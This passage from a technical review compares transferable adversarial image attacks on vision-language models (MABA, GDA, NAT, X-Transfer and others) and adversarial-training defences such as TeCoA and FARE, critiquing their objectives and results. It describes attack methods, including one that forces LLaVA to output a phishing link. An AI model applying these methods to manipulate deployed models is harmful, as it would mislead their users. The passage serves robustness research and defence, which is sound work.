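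The overlap was 0.112 between LLaVA and CLIP's ViT-L/14 encoder, and 0.156 between ViT-L/14 and SigLIP, another encoder trained on captioned images. Two random selections of 20% of the patches would share 4% of all patches and cover 36% between them, for an overlap of 0.111. LLaVA and ViT-L/14 therefore agree no better than chance on this measure, even though LLaVA uses ViT-L/14 as its encoder.

Agreement improved when the study used a caption to locate the relevant regions. Grad-ECLIP finds the patches that contribute most to CLIP's match between a picture and a text, and its top patches overlapped with LLaVA's by 0.223. Hiding these patches also removed more keywords from the victims' captions than hiding the same number of random patches.

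Different regions cannot be the whole explanation. LLaVA's overlap with ViT-L/14 (0.112) is almost the same as its overlap with the smaller ViT-B/16 (0.109). But VT-Attack, an earlier displacement attack, succeeded against LLaVA on 46.0% of images with ViT-L/14 as the surrogate and on 28.4% with ViT-B/16. Sharing an encoder evidently helps transfer in a way not captured by this measure of overlap.

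The study's own attack, GDA, concentrates the perturbation on the regions that match a caption of the photograph. It maximizes three distances together: between the altered image and the caption, between the altered and the original image, and between the patches for each noun phrase and what those patches originally represented. It also gives each pixel a different limit. If Mᵢ is the relevance of pixel i and M̄ is the average relevance, the limit is

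εᵢ = ε · (r + (1 − r) · Mᵢ/M̄)

With ε = 8/255 and r = 0.2, an irrelevant pixel may change by 1.6/255, while a pixel with three times the average relevance may change by 20.8/255. The average limit is still 8/255, but the baselines had to keep every pixel within 8/255. The study also tested GDA with a uniform limit, which allows a fairer comparison. The table gives success rates on captions.

| Victim | VT-Attack | GDA, uniform limit | GDA, varying limits |
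|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 46.0% | 48.8% | 55.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 31.4% | 31.2% | 39.0% |
| InternVL3 | 31.6% | 35.4% | 41.2% |

Under equal perturbation limits, GDA has a small lead on two models and none on the third. Most of its advantage comes from being allowed to make larger changes in the regions that matter. This supports the idea that perturbing some regions is more effective than perturbing others, but it is weaker evidence that GDA has a better objective.

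### The Modality Alignment Breaking Attack

Li and colleagues designed MABA to damage both the encoder's output and the match between images and text that the adapter depends on. Their starting point is the embedding T(c) of the photograph's true caption c. The basic attack moves the image away from it:

minimize cos(E(x + δ), T(c)) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Unlike VEAttack, this attack needs a correct caption for every photograph. It is still untargeted, because it moves away from the caption and any wrong answer from the victim model counts as a success.

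MABA adds a penalty on what Li and colleagues call discriminative features. At several middle layers of the surrogate, the attack subtracts the average patch embedding from each patch embedding, which leaves only the differences between patches. In a picture of a bird on a lawn, for example, the patches containing the bird would stand out from the many similar patches of grass. A singular value decomposition then splits these differences into separate patterns and gives each a singular value, σᵢ, that measures its strength. The penalty is the sum over the ten strongest patterns,

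S = Σᵢ σᵢ^2.5

averaged over layers 12 to 17. The exponent concentrates the effort on the strongest patterns, since a singular value of 4 contributes 32 times as much as a singular value of 1. Minimizing S makes the patches harder to tell apart.

Li and colleagues chose this penalty after measuring the effects of AttackVLM, AnyAttack and FOA on four encoders. All three attacks weakened the ten strongest patterns, and the stronger attacks weakened them more. These attacks are targeted, so the effect is not limited to untargeted attacks.

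The last component is a surrogate adapter, which Li and colleagues call a projector. It is a matrix A that reduces the surrogate's embeddings from 768 numbers to 676. They train it to maximize an estimate of the mutual information between images and their captions, meaning how much knowing one reveals about the other. The full objective is

minimize cos(AᵀE(x + δ), AᵀT(c)) + 0.36 · S

(The printed formula adds together two terms, although one should be maximized and the text says to minimize the other. This version follows the text.) The name "adapter" overstates what A does. A real adapter converts many patch embeddings into inputs for a language model, whereas A discards about an eighth of the dimensions of CLIP's overall embedding. A can pick out the dimensions in which CLIP matches images to captions, but it contains no information about any victim model's adapter.

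For the main test, Li and colleagues used 1,000 MS-COCO photographs, a perturbation budget of 16/255 and 30 search steps. MABA's only surrogate was CLIP's ViT-L/14, an encoder that none of the victims used. The table shows the average scores GPT-4o gave the captions, and lower scores mean a stronger attack.

| Victim | No attack | AttackVLM | AnyAttack | FOA | MABA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2, trained on MS-COCO captions | 77.3 | 73.6 | 71.3 | 72.0 | 56.1 |
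| MiniGPT-4 | 63.7 | 46.6 | 50.6 | 46.3 | 16.4 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 82.0 | 68.5 | 66.2 | 57.5 | 43.0 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 73.9 | 55.7 | 50.3 | 47.1 | 26.7 |
| QwenVL2.5-7B | 80.5 | 62.3 | 55.5 | 47.2 | 26.9 |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 79.6 | 61.3 | 56.4 | 43.8 | 29.9 |
| InternVL3-8B | 79.8 | 68.9 | 62.1 | 43.0 | 27.2 |

MABA lowered the score by 58% on average, compared with 33% for FOA. It also lowered the scores of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 81–85 to 39–44, but Li and colleagues did not run the other attacks on these commercial models. For a version of LLaVA with an adversarially trained encoder and a jointly tuned adapter, the score fell only from 68.6 to 66.9.

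A larger language model gave little protection. QwenVL2.5 scored about the same under attack with 3 billion parameters as with 72 billion. The InternVL3 models with a much larger vision encoder were more robust, but their language models were also larger. These results are consistent with the attack doing its damage before the language model processes the image.

### Is the missing target responsible?

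Li and colleagues argue that earlier attacks on vision-language models had limited effect because they ignored the adapter and because they used a chosen target, which "inherently limits the attack strength" and tightly constrains the direction of the search. The table above seems to support their explanation, since the only untargeted attack performs best on every model.

Li and colleagues cite two works for their claim about targets, but neither matches the setting in which they make it. They class the first, Schlarmann and Hein's *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (2023), as white-box. A white-box result can show that a target makes an attack harder, but not that it makes transfer worse. In the second, Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2021) ask in their title whether targeted attacks can transfer between two models that have no labels in common. This is a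 particular difficulty for classifiers, because the victim may have no label for what the attacker wants, whereas a captioning model can name almost anything.

The objective itself also gives reason to doubt that removing the target frees the search. With embeddings scaled to length 1, AttackVLM's text version maximizes E(x + δ) · T(s) for a target sentence s. MABA's basic version minimizes E(x + δ) · T(c), which is the same as maximizing

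E(x + δ) · (−T(c))

Targeted and untargeted attacks each push the embedding in one fixed direction. The targeted attack uses T(s), and the untargeted attack uses −T(c), which points away from the true caption. Dropping the target therefore leaves the search just as constrained. A targeted attack can also include the push away from the true caption, as O-Attack does by following T(s) − T(c).

A target could also limit an attack that only partly succeeds. Moving an image part of the way from its true caption, in any direction, may be enough to produce a wrong answer, whereas the victim model may still process an image moved part of the way towards a target picture much like the original. Testing this requires two attacks that differ only in their goal, but MABA differs from the targeted baselines in several other ways.

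GPT-4o's score measures distance from the true caption, while the baselines (AttackVLM, AnyAttack and FOA) are designed to get close to a target. The comparison is fair for an attacker who only wants errors, but it does not show how often the baselines reached their targets or how the same methods would have performed without a target.

MABA uses the true caption of each photograph, which the targeted baselines do not need. It also adds the projector and the penalty on strong patterns, and borrows a method of varying the image during the search from DRA, the untargeted attack in *Boosting Transferability in Vision-Language Attacks via Diversification along the Intersection Region*. Thirty steps may also be too few for FOA, because it builds on M-Attack, which uses 300. However, FOA and AnyAttack had the advantage of three surrogates, compared with one for MABA.

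A separate problem is that Li and colleagues trained the projector on the MS-COCO test split from which they drew their 1,000 test photographs, together with the matching captions, so its training data probably included the test images and captions. MABA would have had each photograph's caption anyway, so the overlap does not reveal a hidden answer. But the projector may fit these pairs better than it would fit new ones, and the results do not show how well MABA works with a projector trained on other data.

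Li and colleagues' ablations vary how many patterns the penalty covers and how strongly it favours the largest, and compare the results on QwenVL2.5-7B. Every version is untargeted, so the ablations test only the penalty and don't isolate the effect of having no preset target. The main experiment uses the settings that did best in these tests, so its result for QwenVL2.5-7B may slightly overstate how well the attack works.

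The appendix compares untargeted attacks on models that match images with captions rather than write captions. An attack succeeds if the correct match ranked first before the attack and no longer does afterward. The surrogate is CLIP's ViT-B/16, and the table gives the attacks' success rates when models retrieve captions for MS-COCO images.

| Untargeted attack | CLIP, ResNet-50 version | ALBEF | TCL |
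|---|---|---|---|
| SGA | 57.0% | 31.5% | 25.3% |
| DRA | 71.2% | 50.4% | 44.8% |
| SA-AET | 76.8% | 55.1% | 53.9% |
| MABA | 85.6% | 63.6% | 62.3% |

Of the four untargeted attacks, the best succeeds about twice as often as the worst on ALBEF and more than twice as often on TCL. MABA includes DRA's image variations, so its lead over DRA is the best available estimate of what MABA's own components add. That lead averages 12.9 points across these three models, both search directions and both datasets. Li and colleagues again trained the projector on the test pairs, so part of the lead may come from this overlap between training and test data.

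These figures cannot be compared directly with the caption results, which use a different task and scale, but they show that design choices can produce large differences between attacks with the same goal. MABA's lead of about 20 points over FOA on QwenVL2.5-7B could come largely from such choices. Running DRA on the captioning models would have helped settle this, but Li and colleagues compared it with MABA only on matching.

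*Grounding-Driven Attack* estimates how much the true caption helps an untargeted attack. When the attack only pushed the altered image away from the original, it succeeded on 39.0% of images against LLaVA and 25.0% against Qwen2.5-VL. Also pushing the image away from the caption raised these rates by about five points, to 44.2% and 30.0%.

A rough comparison across studies also gives little sign that requiring a target makes attacks less successful. *Grounding-Driven Attack* reports that Attack-Bard, which simply displaces the image embedding, used three CLIP surrogates and a budget of 8/255 to make GPT-5.4 caption 53.3% of images wrongly. With the same number of CLIP surrogates and the same budget, O-Attack made GPT-5.4 describe the chosen scene for 52% of images. The photographs and judges differed, so the rates are not precisely comparable. But O-Attack's condition for success was much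 stricter, and its rate of wrong captions of any kind was probably higher than 52%.

Researchers could easily use MABA to compare untargeted and targeted attacks directly. They would replace −T(c) with the embedding of a target sentence and keep the projector, penalty, image variations, surrogate and number of steps. They would train the projector on photographs outside the test set, then score both versions by how far the captions depart from the truth. Li and colleagues say that MABA could in principle work with a target, but leave that version to future research.

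## How varied the perturbations found are

Removing the target from an attack cannot reduce the set of perturbations that count as success, but the attack may still find only a narrow range of them. *NAT* (Nakka and Alahi, 2025) studied two earlier generators trained without a target, LTP and BIA, which learn to alter a photograph so that a classifier responds differently to it than to the original. This goal doesn't specify a label or pattern, yet each generator added nearly the same texture to every photograph.

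### Why the pattern repeats

LTP's loss measures the change in one middle layer of the surrogate, a VGG-16 network. The layer has 512 channels, which Nakka and Alahi call neurons, and each responds to some visual pattern wherever it occurs in the image. If fⱼ(x) is the response of neuron j to the photograph x, and x_a is the altered photograph, LTP trains its generator to

maximize Σⱼ ‖fⱼ(x_a) − fⱼ(x)‖²

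Nakka and Alahi measured how much the perturbation changed each neuron's response. One response changed a lot, a handful changed moderately, and 424 of the 512 hardly changed. They then synthesized images that strongly activate the eight most affected neurons. These images all showed circular textures like the one in the perturbation.

The squared distance may encourage this. Moving one neuron by 10 units adds as much to the sum as moving 100 neurons by 1 unit each, so once a generator has found a sensitive neuron, pushing that neuron further increases the sum most. BIA uses a cosine instead and still repeats its pattern, so there must be another reason. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) points to one. If we compute a classifier's gradient at many images and scale each gradient to length 1, a few directions account for much of what the gradients have in common.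 Earlier experiments had found successful perturbations for many images within those few directions, and even the single most common direction worked well. Once a generator has found such a direction, producing other patterns would improve its results little.

Mopuri, Ojha and colleagues (2017), in *NAG*, had already tried to prevent this kind of collapse. Their generator turns a random list of ten numbers into a universal perturbation, so different lists can give different perturbations. The main loss only lowers the classifier's confidence in its original label. A generator could do that with a few effective patterns, so they added a second term that rewards different outputs when two perturbations are added to the same image. Individual perturbations from this generator beat an earlier universal attack on 33 of 36 combinations of surrogate and victim, including white-box ones, but this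 comparison doesn't measure how much the perturbations differ.

### One generator for each neuron

Nakka and Alahi trained many generators and gave each a single neuron to disturb:

maximize ‖fⱼ(x_a) − fⱼ(x)‖²

They first trained all 512 generators on about 3% of the ImageNet training images, which took 15 minutes per generator, and ranked them by how well their perturbations transferred to DenseNet-121. They then trained the best 40 on the full set. The test used 5,000 photographs, 41 victim models and an L∞ budget of 10/255. An attack succeeds if it changes the label the victim model predicts, and when several tries are allowed, one success is enough.

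| Victims | Best earlier generator | NAT, one try | NAT, 10 tries | NAT, 40 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 convolutional networks | 71.5% | 84.0% | 93.9% | 96.2% |
| 7 transformers | 18.9% | 25.0% | 44.9% | 53.5% |
| 18 hybrid or efficient networks | 35.4% | 53.6% | 74.1% | 79.1% |

With one try, NAT averages about 61% over all 41 victim models, and LTP, the best earlier generator overall, averages 46%. This matches the paper's claim of an improvement of over 14%, if that means percentage points. BIA did slightly better than NAT on AlexNet and two vision transformers. Some of the improvement may come from selection, because NAT's first try uses the top-ranked of 512 generators, while each earlier method had one.

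Nakka and Alahi also tested victim models trained to distinguish bird species, aircraft or cars, although the generators were trained only on ImageNet. With one try, NAT lowered these victims' average accuracy from 90.8% to 40.9%, while the best earlier generator, FACL, lowered it to 44.1%. The abstract reports a 4% advantage, but these averages differ by only about 3 points. NAT was the strongest attack on five of the nine victims, but it was weaker than an earlier generator on all three ResNet-50s. With ten tries, NAT lowered the average to 18.0%.

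### Do the generators fool different images?

Nakka and Alahi report that a few extra tries raise the success rate by more than 20%. Across the 41 victim models, it rises from about 61% with one try to 77% with ten and 81% with forty. Ten tries therefore add 16 points, a relative gain of 27%.

The total rises with extra tries only if some perturbations fool images that earlier ones did not, which is better evidence of variety than patterns that look different. However, a later generator may just be stronger against that victim. One generator did best on 23 of the 41 victims, and it was not the one Nakka and Alahi tried first. Adding it could raise the total even if it fooled every image that the first one fooled, and others too. The continued rise between 10 and 40 tries is harder to explain this way, because a lower-ranked generator would have to outdo all of the first ten. Comparing the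 total with the success of the best single generator on each victim would test this directly.

Different tries also fool the model on many of the same images. If each try fooled a transformer on a random 25% of images, independently of the others, two tries would fool it on 44%, but NAT needed ten to reach 45%. Part of this overlap probably arises because images near a decision boundary change label under almost any pattern. For the same reason, forty random textures would also do better than one. Nakka and Alahi did not compare NAT with a set of random textures or with ten LTP generators trained from different starting points, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from giving each generator its own neuron. They acknowledge that some of the 40 generators disturb similar concepts. The generator trained on neuron 241 produces much the same pattern as LTP and BIA.

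NAT is still an untargeted attack because it doesn't aim for a particular output, but its variety comes from adding a narrower goal inside the network. Giving a search different labels to aim at has a similar effect. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) compared untargeted searches from five random starting points with searches aimed in turn at nine wrong labels. The targeted searches left defended classifiers with lower accuracy in 35 of 36 cases for one attack and 29 of 32 for another. They had the advantage of nine runs against five, but Gowal and colleagues mostly found the same result with equal computation.

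### The surrogate as a second choice

An attacker's choice of surrogate can matter more than the search method. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), a study of medical image classifiers, six search methods had transfer rates between 80.5% and 81.4%. Combining the gradients of several surrogates raised the rate to 92.3%.

Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, took this much further with up to 64 CLIP encoders. (They are a different group from the Huang and colleagues who combined text and picture targets.) Their attack builds one universal perturbation, with an L∞ budget of 12/255, that pushes the embedding of any image away from where it was. Computing gradients through every encoder at every step would be slow, so each step uses only the k encoders with the highest scores:

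score of encoder i = Rᵢ + √(2 ln n / nᵢ)

Rᵢ is a running average of how similar encoder i's outputs still are for the altered and original images, so it is high for encoders that the perturbation does not yet fool. nᵢ is the number of times the attack has chosen encoder i, and n is the total number of choices. The second term therefore favours encoders that the attack has rarely chosen.

Huang and colleagues tested the perturbations on nine CLIP encoders outside the pool, using image classification on eight datasets. The success rate is the share of the original accuracy that the attack removes.

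| Encoders in the pool | Encoders used per step | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 48.4% |
| 16 | 4 | 69.2% |
| 32 | 8 | 73.6% |
| 64 | 16 | 75.6% |

Each doubling of the pool after 16 adds less than the one before. The number of encoders per step also grows with the pool, but this probably matters little, because with a pool of 16, using one encoder per step did about as well as using all of them and took 0.3 GPU-days instead of 8. Against vision-language models, the benefit of a larger pool depended on the victim and the task. When the pool grew from one surrogate to 64, success against BLIP-2 in captioning MS-COCO photographs rose from 18.9% to 64.1%, while success against MiniGPT-4 in answering questions about VizWiz photographs, which were taken by blind people, fell from 5.7% to 4.0%.

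Huang and colleagues' ablation suggests that the pool of encoders matters more to the attack's success than the scoring rule, which they consider the main reason for it. Choosing encoders at random from the pool of 16 gave 66.9%, 18.5 points above the single surrogate, and the scoring rule added only 2.3 points.

Adding encoders to the pool does not make the perturbations more varied, because a perturbation has to fool every encoder and each added encoder can only shrink the set that does. The pool helps because the perturbations that remain are more likely to work on an unseen encoder. *Direction-Aggregated Attack for Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2021) found something similar with separate surrogates, computing perturbations on four ImageNet classifiers and measuring the cosines between them. Its own attack, designed to transfer better, generally produced perturbations that were more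 alike across the four classifiers than those of earlier attacks, so better transfer can go with less variety.

The surrogate's training data also affect which patterns the search finds, even when the attack has no preset target. The untargeted perturbations from X-Transfer often resemble buildings with scraps of meaningless text, and those made with CLIP encoders trained on satellite and aerial images resemble such images.

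### Correcting for the surrogate's preferences

*Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* tried to isolate this preference, which it calls surrogate-specific bias. It computed untargeted perturbations on CLIP from three kinds of image: an ordinary photograph, random noise that changed at every step, and the average of the dataset's images. It then added each perturbation to the photograph. The perturbations computed from noise or the average image lost more of their effect on ALBEF and TCL, which combine image and text differently from CLIP, than on a CLIP model with a convolutional encoder. Their gradients were also less aligned with those of ALBEF and TCL. The paper reports success on each victim relative to success on the surrogate, so these results show how well the perturbations transferred but not how strong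 they were on the surrogate.

The proposed remedy, DeBias-Attack, uses the average image with a little noise added to estimate the surrogate's preferred direction. If g is the gradient for the photograph and r the reference gradient, the corrected gradient is

g − 0.9 · (max(g · r, 0) / ‖r‖²) · r

This removes 90% of the part of g that points along r, and changes nothing if the two gradients oppose each other. The next step combines the result with an ordinary gradient, so the correction weakens the surrogate's preference but doesn't eliminate it.

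On Flickr30K, with CLIP's vision transformer as surrogate, DeBias-Attack succeeded in 61.5% of caption searches on ALBEF, compared with 51.8% for the best earlier attack. From TCL to ALBEF, which share an architecture, it reached 93.4%, below the best earlier attack's 98.7%, but from ALBEF to TCL it did best, with 97.7%. If the correction also removes directions that closely related models share, that would explain the first of these two results but not the second. The attack also replaces a word in the caption, so these rates do not measure the effect of the image perturbation alone.

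DRA, the 2024 attack in *Boosting Transferability in Vision-Language Attacks via Diversification along the Intersection Region*, tried to reduce overfitting by varying where the search computes its gradients. At each step, it takes five points from the triangle formed by the original image, the previous altered image and the current one:

e = βx + γxₜ₋₁ + ηxₜ, with β + γ + η = 1

DRA computes a gradient at each sampled point and keeps the one that moves the current image furthest from its caption. With ALBEF as surrogate and CLIP's vision transformer as victim, DRA succeeded in 46.3% of caption searches, compared with 36.7% for SGA, the attack it builds on. In the ablation, more of the gain on CLIP victims came from a change in how the attack alters the caption, while more of the gain on TCL came from the sampled points. Sampling seven points instead of five did not help. The "diversification"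 in the paper's title therefore refers to the points where the attack computes gradients, and the attack still returns one perturbation per image. The triangle from which it samples these points is a thin slice of the region the perturbation budget allows, because the last two images differ by only one small step.

### Measuring variety

The simplest measure of variety is the angle between perturbations. *GuidedRay* (2026), which describes a targeted attack that queries the victim, averages the cosine over all pairs in a set of m directions:

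A = (2 / (m(m − 1))) · Σᵢ₍ᵢ<ⱼ₎ cos(δᵢ, δⱼ)

An average near 1 means the directions are almost identical. *GuidedRay* warns that spreading directions out indiscriminately can discard useful information about the target, so a low average is of little use unless the directions also produce successful attacks.

The angle between two perturbations can make them look more different than they are. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, computed five untargeted universal perturbations for GoogLeNet by going through the same images in different orders. No pair had a cosine above 0.1, which they took as a sign of diversity, but they also noticed that the five had a similar pattern. Mopuri and colleagues describe repeated runs of the same method as ending up very close together. Shifted textures could explain why similar perturbations have such low cosines.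 If two perturbations consist of the same regular stripes, but one is shifted by a quarter of the stripe spacing, the cosine between them is zero, although a convolutional network may respond to both in much the same way.

Noise also lowers the overall cosine similarity between perturbations. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) compared untargeted perturbations that different algorithms had computed for the same image, and their noisy parts had almost no similarity. After averaging had removed the noise, the cosines within the outline of the pictured object were between 0.43 and 0.64.

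The rank of a set of perturbations is the number of independent directions it spans, and it can reveal structure that the average angle hides. Suppose ten perturbations form two groups of five, with identical perturbations in each group and a right angle between the groups. Of the 45 pairs, 20 have a cosine of 1 and 25 a cosine of 0, so the average is 0.44. Ten perturbations in which every pair has a cosine of 0.44 have the same average, but they span ten directions instead of two. Because plain rank counts even a trace of noise as a full direction, a weighted version is more useful:

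effective rank = m² / Σᵢ Σⱼ cos²(δᵢ, δⱼ)

The effective rank is 2 for the two groups and 3.6 for the evenly spread set. In related work on low-rank perturbations, Liu and colleagues rebuilt perturbations from only the top 20% of singular values and vectors, and concluded that a few dominant directions make up most of a perturbation.

To see whether two perturbations are useful against different victims, which angles and rank don't show, we can record every image-victim pair that each one fools. Their overlap is the number of pairs fooled by both divided by the number fooled by at least one. It is 0 if each perturbation fools a different half of the pairs, so that together they fool all of them, and 1 if both fool the same half, so that the second adds nothing. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) lists defences that apply the same idea to models,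 training several together so that fewer perturbations fool more than one of them.

### Variety with and without a target

Most of the available measurements cover only one kind of attack.

| Measure | Without a target | With a target |
|---|---|---|
| Angle | At most 0.1 between universal perturbations; 0.43–0.64 between algorithms after averaging | *GuidedRay*, for candidate directions at the start of a search |
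| Rank | Directions shared by gradients at many images | No separate figure |
| Overlap of successes | Only indirectly, from NAT's totals over several tries | Only indirectly, from totals over nine labels on one model |
| Similarity inside the network | Higher in deep layers | Lower in deep layers |

Only the last row comes from a direct comparison. *Graph-Based Similarity of Neural Network Representations* (2021) attacked a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10 with several algorithms, once without a target and once with the same target label for every attack, then compared how the network's layers represented the resulting images. In the early layers, images from different algorithms had similar representations in both cases. In the deep layers, the untargeted images had more similar representations than the targeted ones. The opposite was expected, because the targeted images all received the same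 label. The paper's explanation is that a network can represent images of one class in several ways. Untargeted images may also be more alike because the search can stop at the nearest wrong label, which leaves them closer to the original.

This result is weak evidence against the idea that dropping the target produces more varied perturbations. It comes from one small network under white-box attack, and it concerns the network's responses, which can be similar even when the perturbations are not. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues provide some further evidence from ImageNet. Their universal perturbations had no target but still pushed most images into a few dominant labels, so the errors were not very varied either.

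None of these studies compares the angles, rank or overlap of successful perturbations from targeted and untargeted attacks that are otherwise the same. X-Transfer would be convenient for this comparison because it has both an untargeted objective and a targeted one that moves every image towards a chosen text. Researchers could run both many times with the same pool, budget and number of steps, using a different text for each targeted run and a different random start for each untargeted one. If the untargeted runs keep producing building-like patterns while the targeted runs follow their texts, the untargeted attack will have found a narrower range of perturbations, even though more perturbations count as successes for it.

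## Training models on perturbations made without a target

Researchers can use adversarial training to judge indirectly how much of the possible damage one kind of perturbation covers. They train a model on that kind and test it with others. If perturbations made without a target cover more of what can go wrong, a model trained on them should also resist attacks designed to produce a particular output.

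Several models trained this way resist targeted attacks, but this is partly true by definition, since if no perturbation within the budget causes an error, no targeted attack within that budget can succeed. Real models are only partly robust, so the claim about coverage depends on whether training without a target protects them better than training with one. None of the main studies compares the two.

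### Two ways to make CLIP's encoder robust

Mao and colleagues introduced TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training) in 2022. It treats CLIP as a classifier that compares an image with one text per class, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the closest. Let E be the image encoder in training, T the text encoder and tₖ the text for class k, and let sₖ(z) be the cosine between E(z) and T(tₖ). If y is the correct class of the image x, the loss for a perturbed copy z is

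L(z) = −ln( exp(s_y(z)) / Σₖ exp(sₖ(z)) )

PGD searches the budget region for the z with the largest loss, and training then adjusts E to make that loss smaller.

Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, proposed a method without texts or labels, called FARE (fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings). If E₀ is the original encoder, which stays fixed, the loss is

L(z) = ‖E(z) − E₀(x)‖²

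PGD pushes the embedding as far as it can from its original position, and training pulls it back.

Although TeCoA uses class texts, its perturbations are untargeted, because they raise the loss on the correct class without aiming for a particular wrong one. Comparing TeCoA with FARE therefore tests the effect of using class texts, not a target. The methods also have different training goals, since TeCoA only requires a perturbed image to stay closest to the correct class text, while FARE requires it to keep its original embedding.

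Schlarmann and colleagues expected TeCoA to harm ordinary performance for two reasons. It uses only the class texts of ImageNet, so fine-tuning can distort the embeddings of everything else. It also ignores the length of an embedding. For example, the vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) have the same cosine with every text, but they are different inputs to a language model that receives the full vector. FARE penalizes both kinds of change, so its encoder can replace CLIP's in an existing vision-language model without retraining the other parts.

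They also proved that, for every text t,

|cos(E(x), T(t)) − cos(E₀(x), T(t))| ≤ 2‖E(x) − E₀(x)‖ / ‖E₀(x)‖

The inequality holds for any two embeddings, so we can replace E(x) with the embedding of a perturbed image. Suppose the original embedding has length 10 and the new one stays within 0.5 of it for every perturbation the budget allows. Then the image's similarity to any text can change by at most 0.1. In the AttackVLM experiments, a generated picture of the target was 0.17 more similar to the target sentence than an unrelated photograph was, so perturbing the photograph could not make it match the sentence as well as the generated picture did.

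The best reason to expect target-free training to protect against targeted attacks is that a small enough displacement of the embedding puts every target out of reach at once. This protection depends on how far the strongest perturbation moves the embedding, not on how many different perturbations the search finds. It isn't guaranteed, because PGD may miss the largest displacement, and FARE's loss constrains the embedding that CLIP compares with texts, whereas vision-language models typically use the patch embeddings. Experiments are needed to determine whether FARE protects vision-language models.

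### Class texts compared with no texts

Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP's ViT-L/14 encoder with each method for two epochs on ImageNet, which took about 0.2% of the compute used to train CLIP. They used 10 PGD steps and a perturbation budget of 2/255 or 4/255, then put the encoders into LLaVA-1.5-7B and left the rest of the model unchanged. The table shows results for the encoders trained at 4/255 and attacked with the same budget.

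| Test | CLIP | TeCoA | FARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS-COCO captions, no attack (CIDEr) | 115.5 | 88.3 | 102.4 |
| MS-COCO captions, attacked | 3.1 | 35.3 | 40.9 |
| VQAv2 questions, no attack | 74.5% | 63.2% | 68.3% |
| VQAv2 questions, attacked | 0.0% | 31.7% | 30.5% |
| ImageNet classification, no attack | 74.9% | 75.2% | 70.4% |
| ImageNet classification, attacked | 0.0% | 44.3% | 33.3% |
| 13 other classification datasets, no attack | 73.1% | 54.2% | 61.1% |
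| 13 other classification datasets, attacked | 0.0% | 31.9% | 32.4% |

FARE preserves ordinary performance much better than TeCoA, except on ImageNet, whose labels TeCoA was trained with. The two differ less in robustness. On captions, both models keep 40% of their clean score under attack, so FARE scores higher under attack only because its clean score is higher. FARE's half-point lead under attack on the 13 datasets comes almost entirely from PCAM, a set of tissue images with two classes. FARE's accuracy there is about 50% with or without an attack, which is no better than guessing, and TeCoA's is 44% under attack. Without PCAM, the lead is below 0.1 points. Among the encoders trained at 2/255, TeCoA scored 27.0% against attacks at 4/255, and FARE scored 20.5%.

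For the questions and the classification datasets, the attacks included searches aimed at particular wrong answers, though any error counted as a success. FARE withstood these targeted searches about as well as TeCoA did.

Both encoders also resisted transferred perturbations. Perturbations computed on OpenFlamingo, another vision-language model with CLIP's encoder, cut the undefended LLaVA's CIDEr score to 25.5. With the TeCoA and FARE encoders, LLaVA scored 93.5 and 108.8 on the same images. Those scores are slightly above the clean scores in the table, probably because the samples of photographs differed. This test used an undefended surrogate. Perturbations from a robust one might have done more damage, since Mei and colleagues later found that perturbations computed on FARE transfer better than those computed on ordinary CLIP.

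In a separate, much stricter targeted test, Schlarmann and colleagues tried to make LLaVA output six chosen sentences exactly, including a phishing link and false financial advice, for 25 photographs each. They ran 10,000 steps per attempt because shorter searches succeeded much less often. The undefended model produced the chosen sentence in all 150 attempts at each perturbation budget. At 4/255, the attack succeeded five times against the TeCoA encoder trained at 2/255 and three times against the FARE encoder trained at 2/255. It never succeeded against either encoder trained at 4/255.

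TeCoA thus gave as much protection as FARE here, even though it computes its perturbations against texts. However, the test was unlikely to reveal a difference. Untargeted attacks of the same size cut both models' caption scores by 60%, so neither encoder was close to fully robust, and it is hard to make either model output an exact sentence. Even with a true success rate of 1%, all 150 attempts would fail about a fifth of the time.

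### Moving away from an image, a label or a caption

In *Quality Text, Robust Vision*, Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen (2025) argue almost the opposite of the coverage claim. They think class labels are too narrow a guide, but that perturbations computed without text are not directed at the meaning of the image. Their method, QT-AFT, pushes each training image away from both a detailed caption and its original embedding.

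They perturbed 10,000 ImageNet photographs using several objectives. They then used CLIP's embedding space to measure how similar each perturbed photograph still was to the original, its class text and its caption.

| The perturbation pushes away from | Similarity to original | To class text | To caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean image) | 1.000 | 0.285 | 0.313 |
| Class text (TeCoA) | 0.597 | 0.120 | 0.203 |
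| Original image (FARE) | 0.271 | 0.170 | 0.157 |
| Caption | 0.576 | 0.199 | 0.100 |
| Original image and class text | 0.404 | 0.099 | 0.155 |
| Original image and caption (QT-AFT) | 0.370 | 0.171 | 0.091 |

FARE uses no text, yet its perturbations reduce an image's similarity to its caption more than TeCoA's do. This partly supports the coverage claim, since a perturbation tied to a class label leaves more of the image's other content intact. But adding the class text to FARE's objective lowered the similarity to that text from 0.170 to 0.099 and left the similarity to the caption almost unchanged. A text reference can therefore increase the damage without limiting it to the class. All the objectives in the table are untargeted, and the averages measure how far one perturbation moves an image, not how varied a set of perturbations is.

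After training on ImageNet, QT-AFT had the best average robustness over 16 other datasets and was the most robust method on 12 of them. Its clean accuracy averaged 51.6%, compared with 50.3% for FARE and 43.3% for TeCoA. Putting text back helped, which suggests that perturbations made without text do not have the broadest coverage.

Other recent defences also combine texts with FARE's idea of preserving the original embedding. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes AdvFLYP, which trains on perturbed web images and their texts while matching the original model's features and predictions. The paper's own method, TRAG, uses the text encoder's responses to limit how each image's embedding may drift.

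### AdPO's three reasons

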